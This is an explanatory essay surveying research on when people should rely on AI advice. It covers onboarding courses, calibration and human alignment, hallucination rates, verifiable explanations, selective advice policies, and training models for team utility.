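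The second step is to find regions. An embedding model called CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so that photos close together tend to fit similar descriptions. A region *N* has a center, a radius, a set of weights that stretch or shrink each dimension of the space, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. Regions can also take the AI's answer into account, so a rule may apply only when, say, the AI reports a traffic light. The algorithm looks for the region with the largest gain:

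*G*(*N*) = the sum, over all cases in *N*, of (loss under the person's prior − loss under the recommendation)

Suppose a region contains 200 photos of highways at night. The AI is right on 60% of them and people are right on 80%. If people use the AI's answer on a random half of the photos, they make 40 + 20 = 60 errors. If they learned to ignore the AI there, they would make 40, which is 20 fewer. But if they already ignore it on these photos, a lesson would prevent no errors and waste their time, however bad the AI is. The method therefore has to account for how much people already rely on the AI as well as how often it is wrong.

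In most of their tests, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to hold between 1% and 10% of the data, and at least half of its cases to share the same best choice. Because a case is either in a region or not, standard optimization methods have no gradient to use, so the algorithm replaces membership with a smooth approximation and turns the requirements into penalties. It tries both recommendations, starts the search from 20 different centers and continues from the most promising one. After finding a region, it looks for the next one, counting only the gain that earlier regions have not captured. The majority recommendation applies where regions overlap, and the person's prior applies outside all regions.

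#### The night-time highway

The third step is to describe each region in words. Each photo needs a caption, which can come from a captioning model or from data stored with the photo. The algorithm gives a language model, GPT-3.5, the captions of 15 random photos from inside the region and 5 from outside, and asks for one sentence that distinguishes the two groups. It then looks for two counterexamples, the photo outside the region that best matches the sentence and the photo inside that matches it least. It adds both captions to the next request and repeats the cycle.

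Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a region of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentions a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather but not the absence of cars, because captions list only what a photo contains. The search then finds a city street at night, full of cars, which lies outside the region but resembles the description, and a highway on a clear night, which lies inside but matches poorly. Given these two examples, the language model contrasts a clear highway at night with busy city streets. After one more round, the description becomes a "clear and uncongested highway during the night" in various weather conditions. Combined with the recommendation, it becomes advice to ignore the AI on empty highways at night.

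The descriptions in the study were less precise than the illustration. One region covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photo of a road. The region closest to the illustration was mostly highways at night in clear weather, with a mix of vehicles, and its recommendation was to rely on the AI. Someone who remembered only "highways at night" would not know which rule to follow.

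Two further tests help explain the vagueness. In the first, the algorithm only partly recovered known regions planted in simulated data, scoring 0.41 for exam questions and 0.06 for road photos (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). In the second, the language model had to name an object that a group of photos shared. Showing it examples from outside the group helped somewhat, since without them it described a group of apple photos as "fruit". Ten rounds of counterexamples raised the descriptions' similarity to the right answer only from 67 to 68 out of 100.

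#### Teaching the rules

The course begins with a few practice cases and a "human-AI card". The card describes the AI's inputs, outputs and training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the broad groups of cases where the AI's accuracy is unusually high or low. The learner then takes one lesson for each region. In each lesson, she judges an example while seeing the AI's answer, then finds out whether she and the AI were right. Next she sees the region's description and recommendation, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of other examples. At the end of the course, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

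The learner no longer has to work out the rule herself, as she did in the 2021 lessons, but she depends more on the quality of the description. The course improved accuracy on the traffic-light task but made no difference on a second task, which used exam questions from many subjects.

### Rules from users and developers

People can also find the rules themselves. Lai and colleagues studied this in content moderation, where volunteers face far too many comments to judge one by one. Moderators on Reddit already write rules that report every comment containing a certain word, but these rules also catch harmless comments, such as a joke with a swear word. In what the researchers call conditional delegation, a moderator instead picks words that mark where she trusts an AI. A comment is reported only if it contains one of those words and the AI classifies it as toxic.

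To find such words, the moderator types one into a search box and reads the comments that contain it, along with the AI's verdicts. If the verdicts look right, she adds the word to her list. The interface can also highlight the words behind each verdict and list the words the AI relies on most often. A good list has high precision, meaning most reported comments are toxic, and wide coverage, meaning it catches many toxic comments. Participants in the experiment earned money for each toxic comment reported and lost the same amount for each harmless one, so they had to balance precision and coverage. The rules they wrote made the AI more precise than it was on its own.

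With this method, unlike the others, a person decides in advance whether to rely on the AI for a whole class of comments, and nobody has to review its verdicts within that class. How well the method works depends heavily on the data. Lai and colleagues trained their AI on Wikipedia comments and tested it on Wikipedia and Reddit. Of the 15 words it relied on most, the majority made good rules on Wikipedia, but only 6 beat the AI's ordinary precision on Reddit. For a few slurs on Reddit, reporting every comment that contained the word worked about as well as using the AI, or better.

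Developers are another source of rules, since they test their systems and often know of weaknesses they can't easily fix. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose giving users this knowledge as "behavior descriptions", statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case. A developer might warn users that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails, or that an image captioner often mistakes mountain climbing for skiing. The second warning is more useful because it also suggests the right answer. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

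Developers told earlier researchers that fixing one problem in a neural network often creates others, and the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find. Describing a weakness to people lets them work around it in the meantime.

Warning people about the cases an AI often gets wrong also gives them reason to rely on it more for the others. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on a tenth of the cases. It must then be right almost 96% of the time on the rest. In experiments with simulated AIs, Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI for cases without a description of its behavior.

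### Language models and agents

Language models make this harder because people use them for many different tasks. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why IntegrAI had not helped people with exam questions. They divided the process into four stages: collecting the model's right and wrong answers, describing patterns in the errors, teaching the patterns, and measuring the effect. A lesson at the third stage might be to avoid using the model for linear equations in one variable.

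To decide which patterns deserve a lesson, they use two measures:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

A pattern such as "complex problem solving" could have high coverage and still be useless, because it also fits many questions the model gets right. To exclude such patterns, Stringham and colleagues mostly require an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. They note that a hospital might want warnings about much rarer failures.

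They applied the measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each requires. Leaving aside one skill with an accuracy of zero, GPT-3.5-turbo had five patterns above the cutoff, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user of GPT-4o would have less to learn, but the lesson would not cover the other 89% of its errors. As models improve, the share of errors that a short course can cover may well keep falling.

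Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these patterns. A language model rated each attempt from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). When GPT-4o was given all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, it scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something essential. The comparison is a little unfair to IntegrAI, which was designed to find where people misjudge an AI and here had to look only for the AI's errors. Still, the result supports the suspicion that people in the earlier study learned little about exam questions because the rules were poor. One rule was to ignore the AI on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics".

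Better tools for this stage are appearing. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that generates new test questions for a language model and groups the model's failures into broader failure modes. The search is meant for debugging and monitoring, but the failure modes it finds could also be a starting point for lessons. Someone would still have to check that people can recognize them. In a small study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching helped participants predict a model's failures overall, but they sometimes applied a description to questions it didn't fit.

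Another option is to let people learn from practice instead of giving them rules. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had participants listen to short passages in French and read a machine translation of each sentence. They could keep each translation or replace it with a professional one. A separate AI then used the resulting English text to answer a question about the passage. Participants earned 12 points if its answer was right, minus a share for each sentence they had replaced, and lost 6 points if it was wrong.

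These payoffs create a threshold, as in the earlier calculation of when to accept advice. In a passage of four sentences, replacing one leaves a reward of 9 points. If a participant suspects one sentence, and replacing it would certainly lead to the right answer, she should keep the machine translation only if 12*p* − 6(1 − *p*) ≥ 9, where *p* is the chance that the answer will be right anyway. So *p* must be at least five-sixths. To do well, she has to learn which flaws matter for the question. Practice requires feedback, but nobody needs to find or describe the error patterns beforehand. It worked better for participants who knew some French than for those with only basic skills.

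Proposals for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, are more general. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people who delegate to agents need training in how to communicate with them, evaluate their capabilities and identify the ways they fail. It adds that professions and institutions should limit what people may delegate, depending on how sensitive the task is. Safety would then not depend entirely on how well each user has learned from the training.

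### What the approach assumes

All the methods that teach rules need errors that cluster in regions people can recognize. In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues found only a few small regions of error in one of the best available models for their question-answering task, so for their experiment they simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. It may be even harder to teach people when to rely on today's leading models. Humanity's First Exam, the 2026 test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, includes four variants of each question. When a leading model failed any of the four, it usually failed only one, so a lesson drawn from that failure would be wrong about the other three.

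The approach also assumes that the AI stays the same long enough for the lessons to be useful. If users of GPT-3.5-turbo had learned its five weak spots in school mathematics and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four of those lessons would have been out of date, judged by the same cutoff. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes students who expected the AI built into their programming environment to have the same abilities as the general-purpose AIs they knew, and who needed more than five failures to realize that it didn't. The study concludes that lessons about what to ask a specific AI will probably become obsolete, and that people need the more general skill of revising their expectations.

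Supporters of onboarding have suggested ways to keep it current as models change. Cabrera and colleagues suggest releasing updated descriptions with each new model, and Mozannar told MIT News that training has to evolve along with the AI, which is one reason to automate it. An automated course is quick to rebuild once the data exist. But people's reliance on the old model may not reliably predict how they will use the new one, so IntegrAI would need new records of people working with the updated model. Users would also have to unlearn the old rules.

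The third requirement is data on people, and Mozannar names the amount of available data as the biggest limitation. The cases must be ones the AI did not see in training, or it will look more accurate than it is. Simulations from 2021 indicate that knowing where the learner is accurate matters more than knowing her prior, though rough estimates of her accuracy were good enough. With full information about a simulated person, 30 lessons brought the team within 6.4 percentage points of perfect choices. The gap was 6.9 points without knowledge of her prior, 13.5 without knowledge of where she was accurate, and 16.7 with no teaching.

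The experiments with people did not tailor the teaching to each person. In 2021, the algorithm chose its examples without information about participants' accuracy or priors. For IntegrAI, Mozannar and colleagues pooled the records of 25 people and taught everyone the same regions. Participants could still use the feedback they received to compare themselves with the AI, which let them learn a little about their own strengths relative to it. Before a course could be designed around one radiologist's strengths, she would have to read many scans with known diagnoses.

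## The case for changing what people are shown

Training asks people to remember where an AI fails, and they may have to learn again whenever the AI changes. Another approach changes what appears on the screen, without training people or changing the AI's predictions. A clinician who gets the right information when she decides may not need to remember any rules. The screen could display a rule from a course next to the cases it covers, as Mozannar and colleagues tried with IntegrAI, but most research concerns confidence figures, evidence that people can check, and advice that appears only when someone is likely to need it.

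### Why calibrated confidence can mislead

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence come true. The stated confidence at which it is rational to accept advice depends on how well calibrated the AI is. Yet better calibration does not reliably lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* cites two experiments that found no benefit, including one in which people did better when the confidence figures were skewed.

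Calibration is a limited property because it only has to hold on average over a group of cases. If 30% of all patients need a referral, an AI that reports 30% for every patient is perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for identifying which patients need one. An AI that is calibrated within smaller groups is more informative.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a further problem that arises when the person knows something the AI doesn't. They assume that a sensible person becomes more willing to act as either the AI's confidence or her own rises, other things being equal, and they call such a reliance policy monotone. They then prove that there are cases where the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, but every monotone policy does worse than the best possible policy.

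For example, suppose an AI reads the notes on 200 infants and estimates how likely each is to need a referral. It reports 80% for the half whose notes record fast breathing and 70% for the other half, and both figures are accurate. The clinician, who can see the infants, forms her own low or high suspicion about each one before she looks at the AI's figure.

| Clinician's suspicion | AI's confidence | Infants | Need a referral |
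|---|---|---|---|
| low | 70% | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| low | 80% | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| high | 70% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| high | 80% | 80 | 76 (95%) |

The 20 infants in the second row are mostly healthy. Their notes record fast breathing, but the clinician isn't worried because she can see that they have been crying.

If a missed referral and a needless one are equally bad, the best policy is to refer everyone except those 20 infants, which produces 20 + 4 + 10 + 4 = 38 errors. But to follow it, a clinician would have to refer at 70% and not at 80% when her own suspicion is low, and few people would read a confidence figure that way. If she follows the AI's figures and refers everyone, she makes 50 errors. If she refers only the infants she is worried about, which she could do without the AI, she makes 48, and no monotone policy does better.

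Improving the AI might not help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the AI's confidence is the exact probability given everything it can observe. The problem arises because the person has information the AI lacks, which is also one of the main reasons for leaving the decision to her.

### Aligning the AI's confidence with the person's

The missing condition is what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human alignment. Let *c* be the person's own confidence that the answer is yes, before she sees the advice, and *b* the AI's. Alignment requires that:

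P(yes | *c*, *b*) ≤ P(yes | *c*′, *b*′) whenever *c* ≤ *c*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

Perfect alignment means that if the AI and the person are both at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the answer is yes at least as often in that group. The infant example violates this condition because the rate of yes answers drops from 60% to 20% when the AI's confidence rises and the clinician's suspicion stays low. Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always optimal. If no violation is larger than α, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best monotone policy is at most 2.5α worse than the optimal policy. Violations of up to 2 percentage points therefore reduce accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

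One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The system would first ask the clinician whether her suspicion is low or high. Where the AI would otherwise report 70% or 80%, it would report 60% or 20% if her suspicion is low, and 80% or 95% if it is high. She could then refer every infant with a figure above 50% and make only the 38 unavoidable errors. Her own sense of probability doesn't have to be accurate, because the system learns from past cases how to adjust its figures when she says "high" or "low".

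However, the new figure already includes her judgment. If the multicalibration is exact, then once she has seen the figure, her suspicion doesn't help her predict the outcome any better. Her best policy is to follow the figure, which improves her decisions but leaves her less to decide.

A person's yes-or-no answer would usually give the system too little to work with, because it doesn't reveal whether the person was almost certain or nearly undecided. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* examines systems that merge a person's answer with an AI's prediction, and proves that even the best way of merging them generally fails to preserve the person's calibration.

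#### Evidence from experiments

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of these effects in 15,063 predictions from an existing dataset, made by 471 Americans on four tasks. The more confident the AI was, the more people moved toward its answer, whatever they had believed at first, so the assumption of monotone policies seems reasonable. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone on only one task, recognizing cities in photographs, where alignment was nearly perfect.

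The other tasks fit the theory less well. The researchers scored how well confidence separated the two possible outcomes, from 50 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation. Alignment was worst when people predicted incomes, yet they scored 79.9 with advice, almost the same as the AI's 80.0. Alignment was much better when they judged the period of paintings, but they scored 82.0, compared with the AI's 86.7. The four tasks differ in many ways, so the effect of alignment is hard to isolate.

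A later experiment controlled alignment directly. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 703 people played a card game. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile. They could revise their guess after seeing the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the worst-aligned group, when a low share of the cards shown were red, the pile tended to be redder than the AI's confidence suggested.

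After a first guess that went against the odds, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. But these groups had also seen different cards, which may explain part of the gap. A more practical test kept the biased cards and recalibrated the AI's figures to participants' confidence. The recalibration increased the share of best guesses by only about 2 points. It reduced the largest alignment violation only from 20 points to 12, so a more complete correction might help more.

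Alignment could also make it easier to learn when to rely on an AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider someone who makes *T* decisions and finds out the right answer after each. They measure her regret, the total payoff she loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. If she uses *C* levels of confidence and the AI uses *B*, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

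without alignment, in the worst case: regret of at least √(*C* · *B* · *T*)

with perfect alignment: regret of at most √(*C* · *T* · log *T*)

The second bound doesn't depend on the number of AI confidence levels because the best policy is now a single cutoff on the AI's confidence for each level of her own. With 4 levels for her and 100 for the AI, she has to learn 4 cutoffs instead of the right choice for 400 combinations. In data from two experiments with people, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better when alignment was only approximate. However, that learner was an algorithm with full feedback, and people may learn more slowly or use a different method.

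Another difficulty is that people's confidence changes as they work with an AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's stated confidence. This made some of them less well calibrated, mostly because they became more overconfident, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct answers. A system that had learned how reliable a clinician's "high suspicion" was would need to keep checking whether that had changed.

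### How often models decline to answer

The simplest way for an AI to signal low confidence is to decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The version from October 2026 has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The relevant measure is the hallucination rate:

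hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate therefore covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and it varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

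Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 4%, the first gives one or two wrong answers, so about 97% of its answers are right. With a rate of 59%, the second gives about 24 wrong answers, so only 72% of its answers are right. Someone who switches from the first model to the second should become much more skeptical, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

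A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows more. The most accurate model on the list, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly but was not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Also, when a model declines some questions, people still can't tell which of its other answers are almost certain and which are only probable.

### Evidence that people can check

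A confidence figure gives a person the AI's accuracy in similar cases, but she can use evidence to check whether it is right in this one. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Much research on explanations has instead aimed to describe faithfully how the AI reached its answer. They think such descriptions help people find faults in the AI but do little for someone deciding a single case.

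The main example is a maze, where an AI reports whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person given only a "yes" must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also highlights a path, she can check the answer in seconds by following it. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that take very long to find but are quick to check.

The earlier calculation of when to accept advice can be extended to include checking. As before, a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs an effort λ. Let *v* be the effort of checking the AI's answer. Assume that a check always reveals whether the AI is right and that the person never errs when she solves a case herself. Her expected payoffs are:

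accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)β

solve: 1 − λ

check, then solve if the AI is wrong: 1 − (1 − *p*)λ − *v*

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Accepting its answer is worth 0.4 and solving the problem herself is worth 0.5. If a highlighted path reduces the effort of checking to *v* = 0.1, checking is worth 0.75. But if checking the explanation takes as much effort as solving, *v* is 0.5 and checking is worth only 0.35, so she should ignore the explanation. Checking beats solving only if *v* is less than *p*λ, here 0.35.

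Most explanations do not pass this test. A common kind highlights the words or features that influenced the AI most. If an AI classifies a review as positive and highlights "delightful", the reader learns what influenced the AI but still has to judge whether the reviewer was being sarcastic. A quoted passage from a trusted source is more useful because it can settle a factual question. Explanations that fail the test can also do harm, because people tend to trust an AI more when it gives an explanation, sometimes even when the explanation is poor. The added trust helps only if the AI is better at the task than they are.

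Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments and record whether a person and an AI working together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In five of the tasks, the AI's explanations let people verify its answer, and the team outperformed both in all five. The explanations didn't allow verification in the other 24, and the team outperformed both in only three of them. In those three, the team also outperformed both when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

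The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, and verifiability is partly a matter of judgment. In two of the experiments, for example, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written rationales. Fok and Weld say only one of these allowed verification, the one in which people could interact with an AI. But being able to ask questions may have helped in other ways too.

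Later work gives the theory mixed support. Guo and colleagues found that people given explanations for law school admission questions still accepted the AI's wrong answers, as the theory predicts for explanations that people can't easily check. The quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. Fok and Weld count trivia among the tasks where explanations are verifiable, and the teams did outperform their AI teammates, but players seldom relied on the explanations when they revised an answer. A player who can't recall a name may recognize it when she sees it, in which case the answer itself was easy to check and the explanation added little.

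For many important decisions, no explanation can make an AI's advice easy to check. Predictions about whether a defendant will commit another crime or a borrower will default cannot be verified with evidence available today, because they depend on future events.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

If people can't tell good advice from bad, a system could withhold the advice that is likely to make their decisions worse. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, using predictions of whether defendants released before trial would commit a crime or fail to appear in court. In data from an earlier experiment, they found that people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases, so constant advice would often go to people who don't need it.

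In Noti and Chen's system, a person first estimates a defendant's risk on her own. A second model, the advising policy, then takes the case, the algorithm's estimate and hers as input, and predicts which estimate is closer to the truth. She sees the algorithm's estimate only if the policy predicts that it is closer, and she may then revise her own. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions by 250 people. They then ran an experiment in which 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants under one of five conditions.

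| When participants saw the advice | Correct choices to show or withhold | Accuracy score | Average movement toward the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 32% |
| in random cases | 58.4% | 0.755 | 77% |
| when the policy predicted a benefit | 74.1% | 0.781 | 81% |
| exactly when the algorithm was closer | 100% | 0.825 | 79% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The learned policy beat constant advice, but by much less than perfect selection did. Perfect selection requires knowing the outcome in advance, so its score is the upper limit for better policies.

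The learned policy also changed the kinds of error participants made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, participants with the learned policy wrongly classified as high-risk 23% of the defendants who did not violate the terms of their release, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who did, compared with 42% under constant advice. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

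People also took advice more seriously when they saw less of it, which Noti and Chen call the scarcity effect. Participants who got advice in random cases moved toward it almost as far as those whose advice was well chosen, so people seem to have responded more to how rare the advice was than to how well it was chosen. Showing advice in the wrong cases might therefore do more harm than showing it all the time.

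Another drawback of constant advice was that people began to imitate it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero in their own first estimates. People without advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases and were unusually accurate when they did. People with selective advice kept this strength, predicting zero in 11.0% of cases.

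#### Allowing for advice that people ignore

The best advice isn't always the best action, because people may not follow it. Suppose that sending a patient to a distant hospital is worth 10 and ordering a test at the clinic is worth 8, while what the clinician would do otherwise is worth 4. If she follows 30% of recommendations to use the hospital and 90% of recommendations to test, the expected values are:

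recommend the hospital: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

recommend the test: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6

An adviser that wants the best outcome should recommend the test. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, extend this idea to a series of decisions, in which each action affects the situations that follow. At every step the AI either recommends an action or stays silent. The person follows a recommendation with a probability that depends on the situation and the action, and otherwise falls back on her usual behavior. The AI maximizes the total expected reward minus a penalty, β, for each piece of advice. (This β is unrelated to the cost of errors above.)

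The penalty defines "only when it matters" precisely. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the optimal policy gives advice, doing so and continuing to advise well is worth at least β more than staying silent until the end. The policy therefore gives little advice to experts, who don't need it, or to people who ignore most advice, because it would rarely help them.

One of their algorithms is for an AI that doesn't know how often a person follows advice. It starts by assuming that she always will and lowers its estimates when she refuses. They prove a limit on how many rounds of clearly suboptimal advice the algorithm gives, and it is lower than the known limits for general-purpose methods. In a simulated video game, the AI stayed mostly silent in the stretches that each type of player already handled well. A player who went after stars got little advice where there were no walls, and a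 cautious player got little where there was almost nothing but walls.

The players were programs with a fixed chance of following each kind of advice. But Noti and Chen's scarcity effect implies that real people are more likely to follow advice when it is rarer, so a better model would let withholding advice affect how people respond to later advice.

#### Predicting the effect on the decision

Noti and Chen's policy predicts whether the algorithm is more accurate than the person. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, predict instead whether seeing the information will improve her decision. The two can differ. Correct advice is worthless if she ignores it, and information can confuse her even if it is accurate. For a case with details *x*, let *r*₀(*x*) be the average loss when people decide without the information and *r*₁(*x*) the average loss when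 they have it. Then:

value of information = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

If people err 30% of the time without the information and 18% with it, its value is 0.12. If their error rate rises from 10% to 15% with the information, its value is −0.05 and the system should withhold it. If the system is limited in how often it may show information, it should choose the cases with the highest positive values and leave part of the allowance unused if the remaining values are negative.

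Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore compare different people who judged the same cases under the two conditions, and train models to estimate the loss under each. The resulting policy can be worse than never showing anything, but only by a limited amount. It also cannot be much worse than the ideal policy if the estimates are good. For example, if both policies show information in 30% of cases and the estimated values have a typical error of 5 percentage points, the resulting policy is at most about 4 points worse than the ideal one.

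In tests on existing data, people judging whether emails were fraudulent were right about 79% of the time without AI predictions and 76% with them. The learned policy reached about 81% by showing predictions in roughly 30% of cases. A simpler policy that showed predictions for the most uncertain cases never did better than showing none, because the AI's prediction may not help with a difficult case.

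Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 people to compare the learned policy with letting participants request advice themselves. When people identified objects in noisy images, they were right 80% of the time with the policy and 77% when they made their own requests. For emails the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. People followed 96% of the email predictions they had requested but only 85% of those that appeared unasked. Accuracy on emails would have been 85% if people had followed every prediction the policy showed them.

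### Does this bring back the router?

The main objection to selective advice is that it returns much of the choice to an algorithm. The system decides when a person works alone, and she will usually follow its advice the rest of the time. This comes close to learning to defer and has a similar weakness. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, a system that routes cases must be able to identify which ones the person handles better and which the AI does. That becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when she relies on information the system can't observe.

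Giacchetta and colleagues reply that people still make every decision and the policy only controls what information they get. Noti and Chen go further and defend the transfer. They propose giving the AI the task of noticing when an algorithm is wrong, because people are poor at it. Their policy also uses the person's first estimate, which gives the system some indirect access to what only she knows. The risk algorithm, taken from an earlier study, is separate from the advising policy. It was trained only for accuracy, so its training didn't reward exaggerating a risk to influence her.

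The reply works better for advice that is shown than for advice that is withheld. A clinician can reject a recommendation on her screen. But if she misses a heart murmur and the policy withholds advice because it wrongly predicts that she will do better alone, she has nothing to reject, and she may take the lack of advice as a sign that all is well. A button that reveals the hidden advice would give her back some control, but it would help only if she suspected that she needed the advice. The image experiment suggests that people don't always know when they do.

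## The case for training the AI around the people it advises

Training courses and better displays leave the AI's predictions unchanged, but developers can also train the AI to improve the final decisions instead of its own accuracy. Bansal and colleagues, who derived the threshold for accepting advice, argue that an AI's answer affects the outcome only if the person accepts it. If she would solve a case herself anyway, the AI's accuracy on that case makes no difference, and it may be worth giving up in exchange for better advice on other cases. They compare this to tennis, where the best-ranked player isn't necessarily the best doubles partner.

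The person from the earlier calculation never errs when she solves a case herself, and she accepts any AI answer with at least 75% confidence. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one −1, and the effort of solving a case herself subtracts 0.5. Models A and B each advise her on 100 cases, and both report their confidence accurately.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence, which she accepts | 50 | 70 |
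| Other cases, which she solves | 50, with 70% confidence | 30, with 50% confidence |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Payoff from accepted answers | 45 | 63 |
| Payoff from cases she solves | 25 | 15 |
| Total payoff | 70 | 78 |

Model B guesses on its 30 weak cases, but this does no harm because she ignores its advice there. Model B saves her effort, though her final decisions are slightly less accurate with it (96.5%) than with Model A (97.5%).

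### Turning the threshold into a training objective

An AI that classifies cases usually learns by minimizing log-loss, which is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the AI gives to the true answer. Log-loss rewards a higher *q* on every case, whether or not anyone will use the answer. Bansal and colleagues replace it with the person's expected payoff. As before, she accepts advice if the AI's confidence is at least *c* = *a* − λ/(1 + β), where *a* is her accuracy, λ the effort of solving a case and β the cost of a wrong decision. The objective for each training case is her payoff from accepting the advice or from solving the case herself:

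team utility = (1 + β)*q* − β, if the AI's confidence in its top answer is at least *c*

team utility = (1 + β)*a* − β − λ, otherwise

With the numbers above, the first line becomes 2*q* − 1 and the second is always 0.5. In a yes-or-no case, if the AI gives the true answer a probability of 90%, she accepts it and the payoff is 0.8. At 60%, she solves the case herself and the payoff is 0.5. At 40%, the AI's top answer is wrong, but the payoff is still 0.5 because she doesn't accept it. At 10%, the AI gives the wrong answer a probability of 90%, she accepts it, and the payoff is −0.8.

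The payoff is flat between 25% and 75%, which makes the AI hard to train. Training algorithms adjust an AI in small steps that improve the objective, but on a flat stretch no small step improves it. A new AI with random settings is unsure about almost everything, so it starts on the flat stretch. When Bansal and colleagues tried to train one on team utility, it learned nothing. They got around this by starting from an AI that had already learned to be accurate with log-loss.

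### Higher expected utility, lower realized utility

Bansal and colleagues tested the objective on four real datasets and two synthetic ones, using linear models and small neural networks. They had no human participants and instead assumed someone who never makes mistakes and always applies the threshold, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.

They scored the results in two ways. Expected utility is the formula above. Realized utility counts each accepted answer as simply right (1) or wrong (−1), however confident the AI was. For linear models, switching from log-loss to team utility had these effects:

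| Dataset | AI accuracy, in points | Expected utility | Realized utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Deaths in hospital | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Moons (synthetic) | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six datasets, but realized utility fell on all four real ones. Realized utility also fell for the neural networks on all four real datasets, though it rose slightly on both synthetic ones.

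On the credit risk and reoffending data, the retrained linear model scored 0.5 on both measures, the same score a person would get by solving every case alone without mistakes. Bansal and colleagues explain that the model had learned to be uncertain all the time, and they take this as a sign that some AIs are not worth deploying as advisers. But before retraining, the credit risk model had a realized utility of 0.575, which is above 0.5, so by that measure its advice was worth having.

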